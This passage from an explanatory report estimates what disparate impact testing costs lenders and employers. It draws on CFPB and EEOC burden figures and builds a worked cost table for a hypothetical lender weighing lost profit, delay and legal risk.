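Those estimates draw on other rules, including one on automated valuation models, which estimate property values. For that rule, the CFPB expected a small non-bank firm to spend $23,000 in the first year: $7,000 on writing policies and setting up controls, $10,000 on verifying compliance and $6,000 on training. Each later year would cost a third as much. These figures are a rough guide to the cost of a new disparity testing programme, which involves different work.

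Before the CFPB finished the rule, consumer groups wrote in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the bureau could not produce "a single concrete example" of the harms it wanted to prevent. They also described disparate impact as "deeply embedded in many creditors' compliance functions". If so, many lenders have already paid to set up their testing, and dropping it would save them only the running costs.

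The EEOC's official estimate for employers is more precise, but it covers only the demographic records that the 1978 selection guidelines call for. According to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the agency assumed that each record takes 30 seconds to enter, at $22.94 an hour, the median wage of a human resources assistant.

| | EEOC estimate |
|---|---|
| Employers covered | 887,869 |
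| Job applications a year | 1.85 billion |
| Hours a year | 15.4 million |
| Cost a year | $353.8 million |
| Cost per employer | About $398 |

This works out to 19 cents per application. The EEOC considers the total an overestimate because many employers use online forms that capture the answers automatically. Applicants enter the data themselves at firms with 5,000 or more employees, which employ 36.4% of workers, and employers with fewer than 100 employees can keep simpler records.

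The estimate leaves out everything an employer does with the data afterwards, but an earlier one included some of that work. A 1996 EEOC notice describes an initial estimate of $1.79 per employee for 71.1 million employees, or about $127 million, most of it for reviewing selection processes for adverse impact and for reviewing and validating tests. The two totals can't be added together, because they come from different decades and count different things. But the earlier estimate suggests that analysis once cost more than data entry.

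The EEOC received no comments when it asked for views on the current burden estimate in late 2024, but silence about a routine renewal is weak evidence that employers find the burden acceptable. According to DirectEmployers (2026), the government renewed the record-keeping requirement without change on 24 June 2026, and it now runs until 30 June 2029. The association tells federal contractors to treat their collection of applicants' data as fully in effect. An employer that stopped testing would therefore still have to pay to collect the data.

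Lenders' main cost is staff, and keeping modellers separate from testers adds to it. They spend less on data because BISG estimates race and ethnicity without asking applicants.

### Lost accuracy and profit

A less discriminatory model may also predict less accurately, and that loss lasts as long as the model is in use. The measurements described earlier range from no detectable loss, for the hospital programme that Auerbach and colleagues studied, to 12.2% of expected profit, probably an overestimate, for the less accurate of the two Upstart alternatives. Much of the difference arises because the hospital's algorithm had a poorly chosen target to correct, while Upstart had already tuned its model closely to the outcome it cared about and so had less room to reduce disparities without losing accuracy.

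Hays and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 that found firms can sometimes reduce disparities without losing accuracy. A developer can't know in advance whether this will be possible, and the search is partly a way to find out.

Accuracy and AUC are poor measures of money gained or lost, and some lenders in the interview study by Black and colleagues compared models by expected dollar losses. The invented lender can do the same. Suppose it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default. With its baseline model, it makes 3,760 loans, of which 376 default, for a profit of about $1.5 million. Suppose also that every drop of 0.001 in AUC replaces four borrowers who would have repaid with four who will default, at a cost of $6,000 per replacement.

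| Model | Drop in AUC | Extra defaults | Profit lost | More loans to the protected group | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.001 | 4 | $24,000 (1.6%) | 52 | $460 |
| B | 0.006 | 24 | $144,000 (9.6%) | 80 | $1,800 |
| D | 0.015 | 60 | $360,000 (24%) | 110 | $3,300 |

The lender gives up more for each additional loan as it moves down the table, and the amount given up per loan is a better basis for setting a performance tolerance than a round 1% or 2%. The figure for D is the least reliable because D has a different target, and the apparent loss might even be a gain. C's drop of 0.001 in AUC is small enough to be noise, so C may involve no loss.

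Some changes, such as adding data that makes the model more accurate overall, can both reduce disparities and raise profit. The CFPB predicts that without the effects test, lenders will experiment more with risk-based pricing and automated underwriting, and that competition may pass some of the savings on to borrowers. It also concedes that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more, but it doesn't quantify the gains or the harms.

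### Delay

Computing adds little time to a release. The large lender's 500 candidates need 6,250 hours of processor time, which 100 processors would finish in under three days. An automatic check on models the lender was training anyway adds almost no time.

If a separate team needs a week to test each version and the modellers go through four rounds, testing delays the release by a month. An estimator that modellers can run themselves would return most of those results overnight. The Upstart monitor's search took most of two years, but the monitor was an outside firm learning someone else's model while negotiating over the method. A developer working on its own model should be much faster.

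The cost of waiting depends on how much better the new model is than the current one. If the new model would raise the hypothetical lender's profit by 5%, or about $75,000 a year, each week of delay costs about $1,450. The cost is higher if the current model is deteriorating quickly.

### Legal exposure

Lenders funded much of their testing because they feared regulators. One lawyer told the interviewers that without the fair lending risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and another participant said the fair lending team used news of other firms' settlements to argue for higher standards.

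That fear now motivates less testing at some lenders. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The change matters most outside home lending, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains.

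The CFPB lists fewer lawsuits as one of the rule's benefits. Some commenters on the proposal expected legal risk to rise instead, because private parties or states could still sue a lender that follows the rule. The bureau replied that it had already discussed this uncertainty, and agreed that the rule may affect smaller lenders more, since they have fewer resources for managing legal and compliance risk.

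Test records can also help a plaintiff, so before a lender starts testing, it should budget for acting on the results. A lender that can afford only the testing takes on the legal risk and gets little of the benefit.

### An estimate for the invented lender

Suppose the invented lender's 8,000 applications arrive in one year, and it builds one new model a year and starts with no testing programme. Staff time is assumed to cost $100 an hour and an outside lawyer or auditor $500. The figures for policies and training come from the CFPB's valuation rule. All the hours are assumptions, which a real lender should replace with its own.

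| Item | Assumption | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | $13,000, then a third | $13,000 | $4,300 |
| BISG estimates and test code | 60 hours, then 10 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Computing | 50,000 trainings of four minutes each | $200 | $200 |
| Investigating disparities and building candidates | 120 hours, then 80 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Compliance review and records | 60 hours, then 40 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
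| Outside review | 40 hours, then 20 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| **Cost of the work** | | **$57,200** | **$27,500** |
| Lower profit from model C | Four extra defaults | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Delay | Two weeks | $2,900 | $2,900 |
| **Total** | | **$84,100** | **$54,400** |

The total cost is about 5.6% of the lender's profit in the first year and 3.6% afterwards. The part that Black and colleagues call easy, roughly the test code and the computing, costs $6,200 in the first year and $1,200 a year after that. Nearly all the rest is spent on people interpreting the results, looking for a better model and recording their decisions. If the lender kept its modellers and testers apart and needed a second team to rebuild each model, the investigation could easily cost another $12,000.

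The lender's size affects the cost per application more than any single assumption does. A lender with 100 times as many applications could do much of the same work for a similar sum, so the first year's work would cost it about 7 cents per application instead of $7.15. Model C, however, costs about $3 in lost profit per application at either lender. A large lender therefore mainly has to decide on its performance tolerance, while a small lender has to decide whether it can afford the staff.

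The table leaves out legal exposure because the lender has no good way to estimate the probabilities, but the lender can calculate a break-even point. If defending and settling a discrimination suit would cost $2 million, testing would have to lower the chance of a suit by 4.2 percentage points in the first year, or 2.7 points in a later year, to pay for itself through legal savings alone. A mortgage lender in New Jersey might find that plausible, but a credit card issuer in a state without its own disparate impact rule probably would not, and would have to justify the expense by the 52 additional loans.
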